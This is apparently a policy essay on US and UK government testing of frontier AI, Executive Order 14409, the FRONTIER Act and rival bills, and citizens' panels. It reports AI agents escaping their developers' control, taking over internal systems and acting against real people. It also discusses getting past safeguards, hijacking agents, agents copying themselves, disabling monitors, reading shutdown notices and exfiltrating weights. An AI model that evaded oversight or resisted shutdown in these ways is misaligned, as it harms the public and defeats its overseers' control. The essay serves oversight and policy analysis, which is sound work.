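CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre ran it and leading American models on a common set of tests and placed them on one scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds by

10^(*d*/400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points ahead would solve it 64% of the time, and one 400 points ahead 91%.

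GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and the centre judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at the time. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These comparisons are useful to legislators because they suggest how long a dangerous ability might remain with a few companies before it spreads. NIST (2026) also reports that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese downloadable models, but that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

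UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools the institute's tests of leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In the cybersecurity tests, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's experts also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, though this took longer with newer models. These results concern the companies' main products, on which the US centre has published very little.

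### What a government evaluation needs

If a government wants to know whether a model due for release in a few weeks could help someone attack a power grid, testers need the model early enough for their findings to matter. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a month might allow a test, a repair and a second test. Testers also need more access than customers get, including a version with its safeguards switched off, because somebody may steal the model or find a way past the safeguards.

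The testing bodies also need questions that the model has never seen, and people who can write them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US centre, each of which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests and then score better than they should. The partnership began in February 2025 and published this first test 20 months later, which gives some idea of how long it takes to cover one subject properly.

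Computing power matters because one attempt proves little. To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

attempts. For a model that succeeds half the time, that means 384 attempts for a margin of five percentage points and about 9,600 for one point. If each attempt is an agent working for hours on a simulated network, the cost rises quickly. UK AISI has released a free tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

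Some tests also involve classified information. A chemist without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model has described a real weapon or a plausible fake, and the answer can't go on an ordinary office computer. The America First Policy Institute reports that the US government is short of classified computing.

Testers also have to contain the models they test. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the institute changed its testing procedures afterwards. A government tester can evidently make the same mistake as the companies. The institute did at least tell the public, though the developers' disclosures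 the month before had probably made that easier.

### When the tester cannot give orders

Somebody has to act on what the testers find. CyberScoop reports that voluntary testing with NIST revealed two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's agent software. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known trick for hijacking AI agents. This could have let an attacker control the computer an agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI described the case publicly, and it had a strong reason to fix the flaws because they endangered its own customers.

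If a company disagrees with a finding that would delay a profitable release, the government testers can only try to persuade it, tell other officials or tell the public.

The Fable and Mythos affair of June 2026 shows how little the second option may achieve. The Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, on national security grounds, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier and that its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but that the centre's results had little influence. The president's aides, cabinet members and several business leaders fought over the decision, and some of them later pushed to restore access. The centre also played only a small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's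 GPT-5.6.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence. It works with Britain's cybersecurity agency and supplies evidence to regulators, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the US centre found. These documents may understate the American work, since a company need not publish everything it hears from a government. They also don't show what would happen if an American company refused a British request to hold back a release.

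### The US centre's year

The US centre lost two directors in 2026 and most of its freedom to publish. The main events, from Transformer, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and ABC News, were as follows:

| Month in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall takes over. |
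| May | The Commerce Department deletes details of the centre's testing agreements from its website without explanation. |
| June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409. Officials tell the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. |
| July | Fall resigns. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, becomes acting director. |
| August | The White House finishes a voluntary framework for testing models. |
| September | Trump asks companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. |
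| October | Reuters relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House. |
| November | The Associated Press reports that officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. |

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director. The British institute's director, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was also interim.

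The centre still publishes some of its work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a pause in reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. NIST's list of publications shows that the centre has since released assessments of GLM-5.2 and its successor, a joint British-American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, advice on handling incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. It lists no assessment of an American model since the order, so the public has no recent findings from the centre on the weaknesses of the models most Americans use.

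Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the centre on June 30 to resume publishing, and the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on July 17. His letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), particularly praised the centre's work on Chinese models. The timing doesn't prove that Budd changed anyone's mind. But showing that Chinese models lag behind has obvious political appeal, and a report on an American company's failures would have less support in the White House.

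### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

The order Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

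The Commerce Department, which contains the testing centre, only has to be consulted, through the head of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that this requirement was added late, as a May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation. The draft also allowed 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

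The order addresses a specific but narrow failure. A model that could help make a pathogen or evade its developer's control would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The threshold for coverage is secret, and crossing it does not oblige the developer to do anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres that have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, since they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

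Officials met companies on August 4 to review the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on September 10. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records. It received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

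There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as Scale did with DualChem, but they don't apply to the rules of the process. The administration could publish who decides, how a company can object, how many models have gone through and what happens after a bad result, without helping hackers. Congress could examine the rest in private, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy once examined nuclear weapons secrets.

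The September pact has even less substance. According to ABC News, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Leading companies also agreed voluntarily to share information under Biden, but he gave a named body, his institute, the job of receiving it.

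### Loss of independence or gain in influence

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry or punish a company it dislikes. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that in August the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The Brennan Center argues in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

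There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a test result, but it has had the opportunity. Outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because the centre does not publish its results on American models.

The administration's defenders see the change as a promotion for the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI, according to Reuters. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the two officials the leaders would report to, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Their diagnosis is right, because in the Fable affair the centre had the expertise but almost no influence.

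The remedy has worked poorly so far. Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre around April, about six months before the October report. The centre was later excluded from the Fable decision, and its reports were halted. In November its budget was still $10 million, and no publicly known decision had depended on one of its tests. It is too early to judge the move fully, but the evidence that the centre has lost independence is currently stronger than the evidence that it has gained influence.

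Closeness to a head of government is only part of the problem. The British institute is close to the prime minister too, but it still publishes results on leading models and has admitted a failure of its own, so outsiders can compare what ministers tell them with what the institute discloses. But no statute seems to guarantee this openness, and a future government that wanted the institute to disclose less could probably make that happen.

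### What money can and cannot buy

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has already given it, which is close to estimates of the British budget. That money could pay for testers, computing, secure rooms and a library of private tests, and perhaps for second opinions from outside laboratories. CNAS (2025), another think tank, lists three capacities a government needs for AI: situational awareness, the ability to adapt policy and the ability to respond to incidents. A larger testing budget would mostly improve situational awareness.

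More money can't fully solve the hiring problem. If the law caps salaries or the number of experts an agency can hire, some of the extra money will go unspent. Security clearances also take time, whatever the budget.

A larger budget would not give the US centre the right to test a model without the developer's invitation, or the authority to delay a release. Those powers have to come from legislation, as they did in Europe. Voluntary access may be friendlier and faster while the companies cooperate, and OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the centre. But voluntary access is least reliable when a test matters most, because a company with a worrying model has the strongest reason to limit access.

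Protection from political pressure is the hardest part to secure. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder to abolish. But since the Supreme Court's decision in June, Congress can't stop the president from dismissing the head of an expert agency, and the director of a small centre would hardly be safer. Congress could instead protect the findings by requiring the centre to send every assessment to committees of both houses at the same time as to the White House, and to publish a version without dangerous details by a fixed date. Members of both parties would then already have the results if a president dismissed the director.

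## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress in 2026

Only Congress can give a federal agency lasting power to test a frontier model without its developer's invitation, or to order one shut down. Members of both parties have written bills that would grant one of these powers, but none had become law by early December 2026. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

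### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, but the July text is still formally before the House.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty:

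| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of compliance, and report on the risks of internal use every three months |
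| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" that reports at least every six months |

A company is covered only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from the framework and the audits, even if it were training the most dangerous model.

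A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government test AI models. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

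| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal | Lieu-Moran | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which failure? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Adverse incidents, including loss of control | A dangerous model that keeps running | The creation of superintelligence |
| What evidence? | Developers' tests, outside audits, incident reports | Government tests | A switch supplies none by itself | A ban needs none to begin |
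| What triggers action? | Training computation for most duties, "imminent catastrophic risk" for a shutdown | Training computation | A shutdown order | The ban applies by default |
| Who can act? | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Energy Department | Operators, Homeland Security | Whichever body Congress names |
| Who holds them to account? | Courts, four congressional committees | Congress, through ordinary oversight | Congress, through ordinary oversight | Congress, if it keeps the power to lift the ban |

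Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the government the best evidence, because officials would not have to rely on a developer's account of its own tests. But a test before release comes too late for a model that is already dangerous in the laboratory, as OpenAI's unreleased model was in July.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act, but the answers to most of the five questions depend on the definitions and powers in a finished text. In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. According to a report relayed in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the negotiators acted largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. In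 September, people close to the talks thought the Senate bill was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before the elections.

### Incidents and the office that would receive the reports

The FRONTIER Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but improves on the state's narrow definition of an incident. It would make theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" reportable even if nobody was hurt.

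If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report before the attack on Hugging Face, because its staff knew on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal system. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control or ask any official to define it, a gap Congress could fix with one sentence. A loose definition would include an agent that opened the wrong file. Under the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, OpenAI could have replied that it regained control the same day by shutting the system down.

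The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post. Within 180 days, this official would have to issue three sets of regulations and open two confidential reporting channels.

An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's testing centre, many times its current budget, and let the centre pay experts more than the usual civil service scale, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill authorises no special pay, and no money except fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Its sponsors may expect another bill to supply both. The commerce secretary alone would also appoint the under secretary, so senators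 would not hold a confirmation hearing as they did for members of the Atomic Energy Commission.

The under secretary could adjust the bill's thresholds for computing power and money, but only upwards. This makes sense if ordinary models become large and remain harmless. It is a mistake if small models become dangerous. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with

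10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

operations, and the bill would not cover the result. The under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

### What "catastrophic risk" obliges a developer to measure

A large developer's framework would have to state the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. For weapons, the bill counts only help that is "not publicly available", so a test would have to compare the model with public sources. A company could give one group of chemists the model and another a search engine, assign both the same harmless task that resembles weapons work, and measure how much further the first group gets. For cyberattacks, it could have the model attack a copy of a power company's network. Such experiments are expensive and imperfect, but engineers know how to run them. As is common in legislation, the bill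 leaves the standards to the under secretary's regulations.

Even so, the $1 billion in damage has to come from a "single incident", and lawyers could dispute what counts as one. If one model's agents broke into 1,000 hospitals and did $2 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but the company could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents. A regulation or a court could settle the question.

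The verification organisations would have a much harder job. They would have to judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the test is

*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit in a year, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in that year and *H* is the harm it would do.

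Suppose that a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and that the catastrophe is a pathogen that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, close to the values US agencies use, *H* is $10 trillion. The model passes if *p* is below 0.2%. To estimate *p*, a verifier might multiply the number of serious attempts in a year, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed:

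2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The model passes comfortably, with an expected 1,000 deaths a year. But nobody knows these three numbers well. If each could be three times too high or too low, *p* could be from about 0.004% to 2.7%, and at the upper end the risk would be 13 times the benefits. By testing the model, the verifier can learn something about the safeguards and the value of the model's help, but very little about how many people will try.

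These figures are invented, and a real verifier would consider many kinds of catastrophe, but the example shows a flaw in the test that better data would not fix. By the same arithmetic, an extra safeguard that costs $10 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Yet the model has already passed without it, so the definition gives the verifier no grounds to require it. The test therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more danger in place. Regulators often ask instead whether each further precaution is worth what it costs, and Congress could adopt that rule here.

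There is no accepted method for calculating the risk of loss of control, meaning the chance that a model will evade its developer and kill more than 50 people. Testers can check whether a model is able to copy itself or disable a monitor, and whether it tries to when given the opportunity. But they can't turn the results into a yearly probability, particularly if the model recognises tests. The under secretary could require that number by regulation, but verifiers would be certifying a guess. Requiring particular precautions, such as keeping test agents off the internet, would be more honest until the science improves.

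### What a shutdown order would have to stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could move through the following stages:

| Day | Stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | A provisional order takes effect, normally after the company has had a chance to fix the problem |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
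| 40 | Latest decision on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| About 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it on new findings |

A company that used all its time would leave the secretary five days to issue the final order. If the secretary missed the deadline, the model could go back into service, and the secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. But a company could lose its main product for 45 days before any court reviewed the order, unless it raised a constitutional claim. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

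The order is legally well drafted. It would apply to internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not, and to altered versions of a model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. But people ordered to stop a model also need a way to do it.

A model in use is a large file of weights loaded onto many chips at once. To stop it, operators have to find every place it is running, halt the programs there, cancel the passwords and accounts its agents have been using, and prevent anyone from loading the file again. Halting agents one by one is unreliable. If operators stop each of *n* agents independently with probability *q*, the chance of stopping them all is

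*q*ⁿ

Roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board at OpenAI. A method that stopped each agent 99.9% of the time would stop all of them only about 30% of the time. To have a 99% chance of stopping them all, the method could fail no more than about once in 120,000 attempts. Cutting off the chips or the network is much better because it stops all the agents together, provided that they cannot control the switch.

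Copies make this harder because a developer may have given the file to cloud companies, outside testers and foreign offices, so an order needs an up-to-date inventory. Software can recognise an exact copy from its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Nobody has a reliable general test for whether a rival's new model learned from the outputs of a banned one, so enforcing that part of the order would often depend on records and witnesses.

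If the developer has published the weights, the order can do very little. It would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

The secretary could order a company to stop running a model that only its own staff had used, but would then have to take the company's word that it had stopped or send someone to check. Verifiers would have access to the systems of very large developers. For other developers, officials could compare the company's account with the cloud provider's records of which chips were in use, but the bill creates no inspectors to do so.

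An autonomous model may act before the order arrives. The bill normally requires notice first, and a company's agents may be able to read that notice in its email. If the danger is too urgent, the secretary can skip the notice, but then has to serve the order by a route the agents can't see. The staff carrying out the order would need accounts and monitors that the agents could not alter.

Companies can take precautions that delay the theft of a model, such as capping outgoing traffic from the machines that store it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An agent could send that out of the building in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but it would need more than 18 days if the company capped traffic at 10 megabits a second. A capable agent might find another way out, though. No known method guarantees that operators will be able to shut down a model more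 capable than they are, and more detailed regulations wouldn't change that.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government the power to order a shutdown, but it does not list the ability to carry one out among the things a developer's framework must cover. The Lieu-Moran bill would require that ability. Each bill supplies something the other lacks, but they would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order from Homeland Security on that ground would therefore be unenforceable unless Congress wrote an exception.

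### Preemption and the December 2025 order

The most damaging disagreement has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11 President Trump tried to limit state regulation through an executive order instead. He set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but this one showed Republicans what the president expected from any AI bill and gave Democrats a reason to suspect that a federal standard was mainly a way to get rid of the state ones.

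The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The aim is reasonable because a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Illinois. OpenAI had proposed something similar in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

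The June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill covers fewer subjects (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), but its preemption of state laws has no end date. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, and state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

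The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at. The clause itself is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. The clause might also affect a law that Governor Newsom signed in September, under which California will designate its own independent verifiers by 2028.

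Safety advocates are divided on the bill. An official at the auditing group AVERI called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The Institute for Law & AI had said that the June draft should not pass as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill roughly fits that description. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the bill's preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

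Members of the public, including employees, could send the under secretary confidential reports, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing employees for doing so. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft protected workers across the industry and that the July bill dropped those protections entirely. The same post calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive a court challenge. If judges struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in place, developers would be subject to neither set of rules. A clause ending preemption whenever the federal duties lapse would remove that danger.

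State laws have also given Congress models to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This is a reason to let the states experiment a little longer. The weakness in SB 53's definition of an incident was discovered because the law was in force when OpenAI's agents escaped. A permanent federal law passed in 2025 might have had the same weakness nationwide.

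### The case against legislating

House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump both oppose new restrictions, for overlapping reasons. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson thinks the talk of AI wiping out humanity is overstated. He argues that companies know their own technology and can slow down whenever they think it wise: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He says a government moratorium would bind all of them, and America would lose its lead to China.

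Trump went further in a post on September 14, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for rules that could bankrupt them. He said that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way, and that Google was planning a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He also said that AI and its data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

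A careful opponent could add that nobody yet knows which safety tests work, so a law passed in a panic might make today's tests compulsory, and the largest companies would find it easiest to comply. On this view, people would lose better medicines and cheaper services in exchange for paperwork, and a Chinese laboratory would build the dangerous system anyway. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejects the word "hoax", wants industry to write its own rules first so that Congress can put some of them into law.

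Some of this is right. Existing law does reach AI companies, as California's nuisance suit and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June show. Competition with China is a serious objection to a pause like the one Sanders wants, since a rival that kept developing AI could catch up within months. The worry about small firms explains why the FRONTIER Act places its heavier duties on what cosponsor Scott Franklin called a "handful" of companies (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

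But the argument about China is weak against a duty to report an escaped agent within 72 hours, which would barely slow anyone down. Self-regulation is also weakest where it matters most, because a company that stops for safety's sake bears the whole loss while its rivals gain. OpenAI itself has drawn that conclusion. LaCasse reports that in September it was lobbying Congress for compulsory national rules, which weakens the claim that the companies can manage alone. Trump might answer that OpenAI wants rules that suit OpenAI, but that is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves rather than have none. Existing powers mostly allow the government to punish harm after it has happened, and none of them lets an agency regularly see what is going on inside a laboratory.

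### Which committee and which department

Even members who agree that Congress should act disagree about who should be in charge. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and the speaker decides how long the second may keep it. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted its own text, which would establish an AI centre by statute within the standards institute. If both passed unchanged, the Commerce Department would have two AI security offices reporting to different under secretaries.

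The other bills would give the job to other departments, so other committees would handle them. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have huge computers, secure rooms and staff with clearances, so it could test models for weapons knowledge better than anyone else. Homeland Security already protects power grids and pipelines. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because it would work "out in the open where the public can see it", as she said in September at an event where Sanders and Steve Bannon also spoke. Her point is sound, though the testing centre's troubles this year show that the Commerce Department can be secretive too.

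A sensible law could have Energy run the classified tests and Commerce make the decisions. But each chair whose committee lost some jurisdiction would have a reason to delay it, and there was little time. On September 16, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, urged their leaders to take up AI bills immediately, calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections.

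Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and she was not part of Thune's negotiations. Roll Call reported in September that no bill had enough support to advance.

### What the new Congress could change

Every pending bill expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which removes one obstacle because a Democratic speaker could bring a frontier AI bill to a vote. The party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI.

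Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. Preemption may become harder to agree on, because many House Democrats dislike it and the president has asked for it. The most likely compromise is probably a federal law with strong duties and a preemption clause that expires after a few years, so that Congress has to check whether the duties worked before renewing it. That would be closer to the June draft on timing and to the July bill on subject matter.

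Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reports. It could bring together members who now work on separate committees and build a staff who know the subject. The usual objection is that select committees investigate and recommend but cannot approve bills, so the standing committees would still have to legislate. In 2018 Frank Pallone, who was about to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, called a select committee on climate change unnecessary for much the same reason. The House created one anyway, without the power to approve legislation.

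A joint committee modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would be stronger if it could write bills and see secret evidence. But it would need the Senate's consent, and the chairs who would lose power to it would probably resist. A single committee with all the files could also grow as close to the AI companies as its predecessor did to the nuclear industry. A select committee that lasts two years carries less of that risk, and the House can set one up on its own.

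The House can also investigate without the Senate or the president. Its committees can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath, so a new majority could demand OpenAI's records from May and June 2026, which members of Congress have requested but mostly not received. Companies might contest a subpoena in court for months. But the inquiry could begin in January, and whoever drafts the next bill would know more about what went wrong inside the company than those who drafted this year's bills.

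## Citizens' panels, polls and the 2026 elections

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will answer to a public that wants AI regulated. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of American adults consider it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Such broad support helps anyone promoting a bill, but legislators can't learn from it which bill to pass. Citizens' panels can give more specific answers because their members have time to study the options. Elections can make representatives listen if enough voters care about AI to change their votes.

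### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they knew more about it. It usually has five steps:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite some of these people to take part, usually for a fee.
2. Advocates from opposing sides check a briefing document for accuracy and balance.
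3. Participants discuss the document in small groups with a neutral moderator and agree on questions.
4. They put the questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original survey again in private, without having to reach a consensus.

A citizens' assembly also uses random selection, balanced briefings and questions to experts. But it is usually smaller, meets over several weekends, and ends with recommendations that its members have written and voted on.

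People may change their minds because of the news and not the discussion, so a careful deliberative poll also surveys a control group that doesn't attend. The effect of taking part is then

(participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose support for letting officials shut down a dangerous model rises from 50% to 65% among participants in a discussion, but an AI break-in during the same weeks raises it from 50% to 54% in the control group. The discussion then accounts for 11 of the 15 points.

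Small panels can't measure opinion precisely. Even a perfect random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.13

Sixty people can still produce good recommendations, but a 60–40 vote among them is weak evidence that most of the country would agree.

### Whether informed lay people can judge a technical risk

In 2017 South Korea used a panel of this kind to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on abandoning them. The 471 participants studied the issue for about a month and met for a final weekend. At the start, 36.6% wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop, and 35.8% were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them, and the government resumed construction.

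The Korean panel reached a clear decision on a highly technical subject and disagreed with the president whose government had convened it. That doesn't prove the decision was right. The experts could draw on decades of experience with reactors, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

Dahl noted that rewording the options changes experts' choices about risk as well as everyone else's. In an experiment published in 2004 by James Druckman, another political scientist, this effect shrank considerably when participants discussed a problem with people who had read the opposite version. This suggests that a mixed discussion group may judge risks more consistently than its members would alone.

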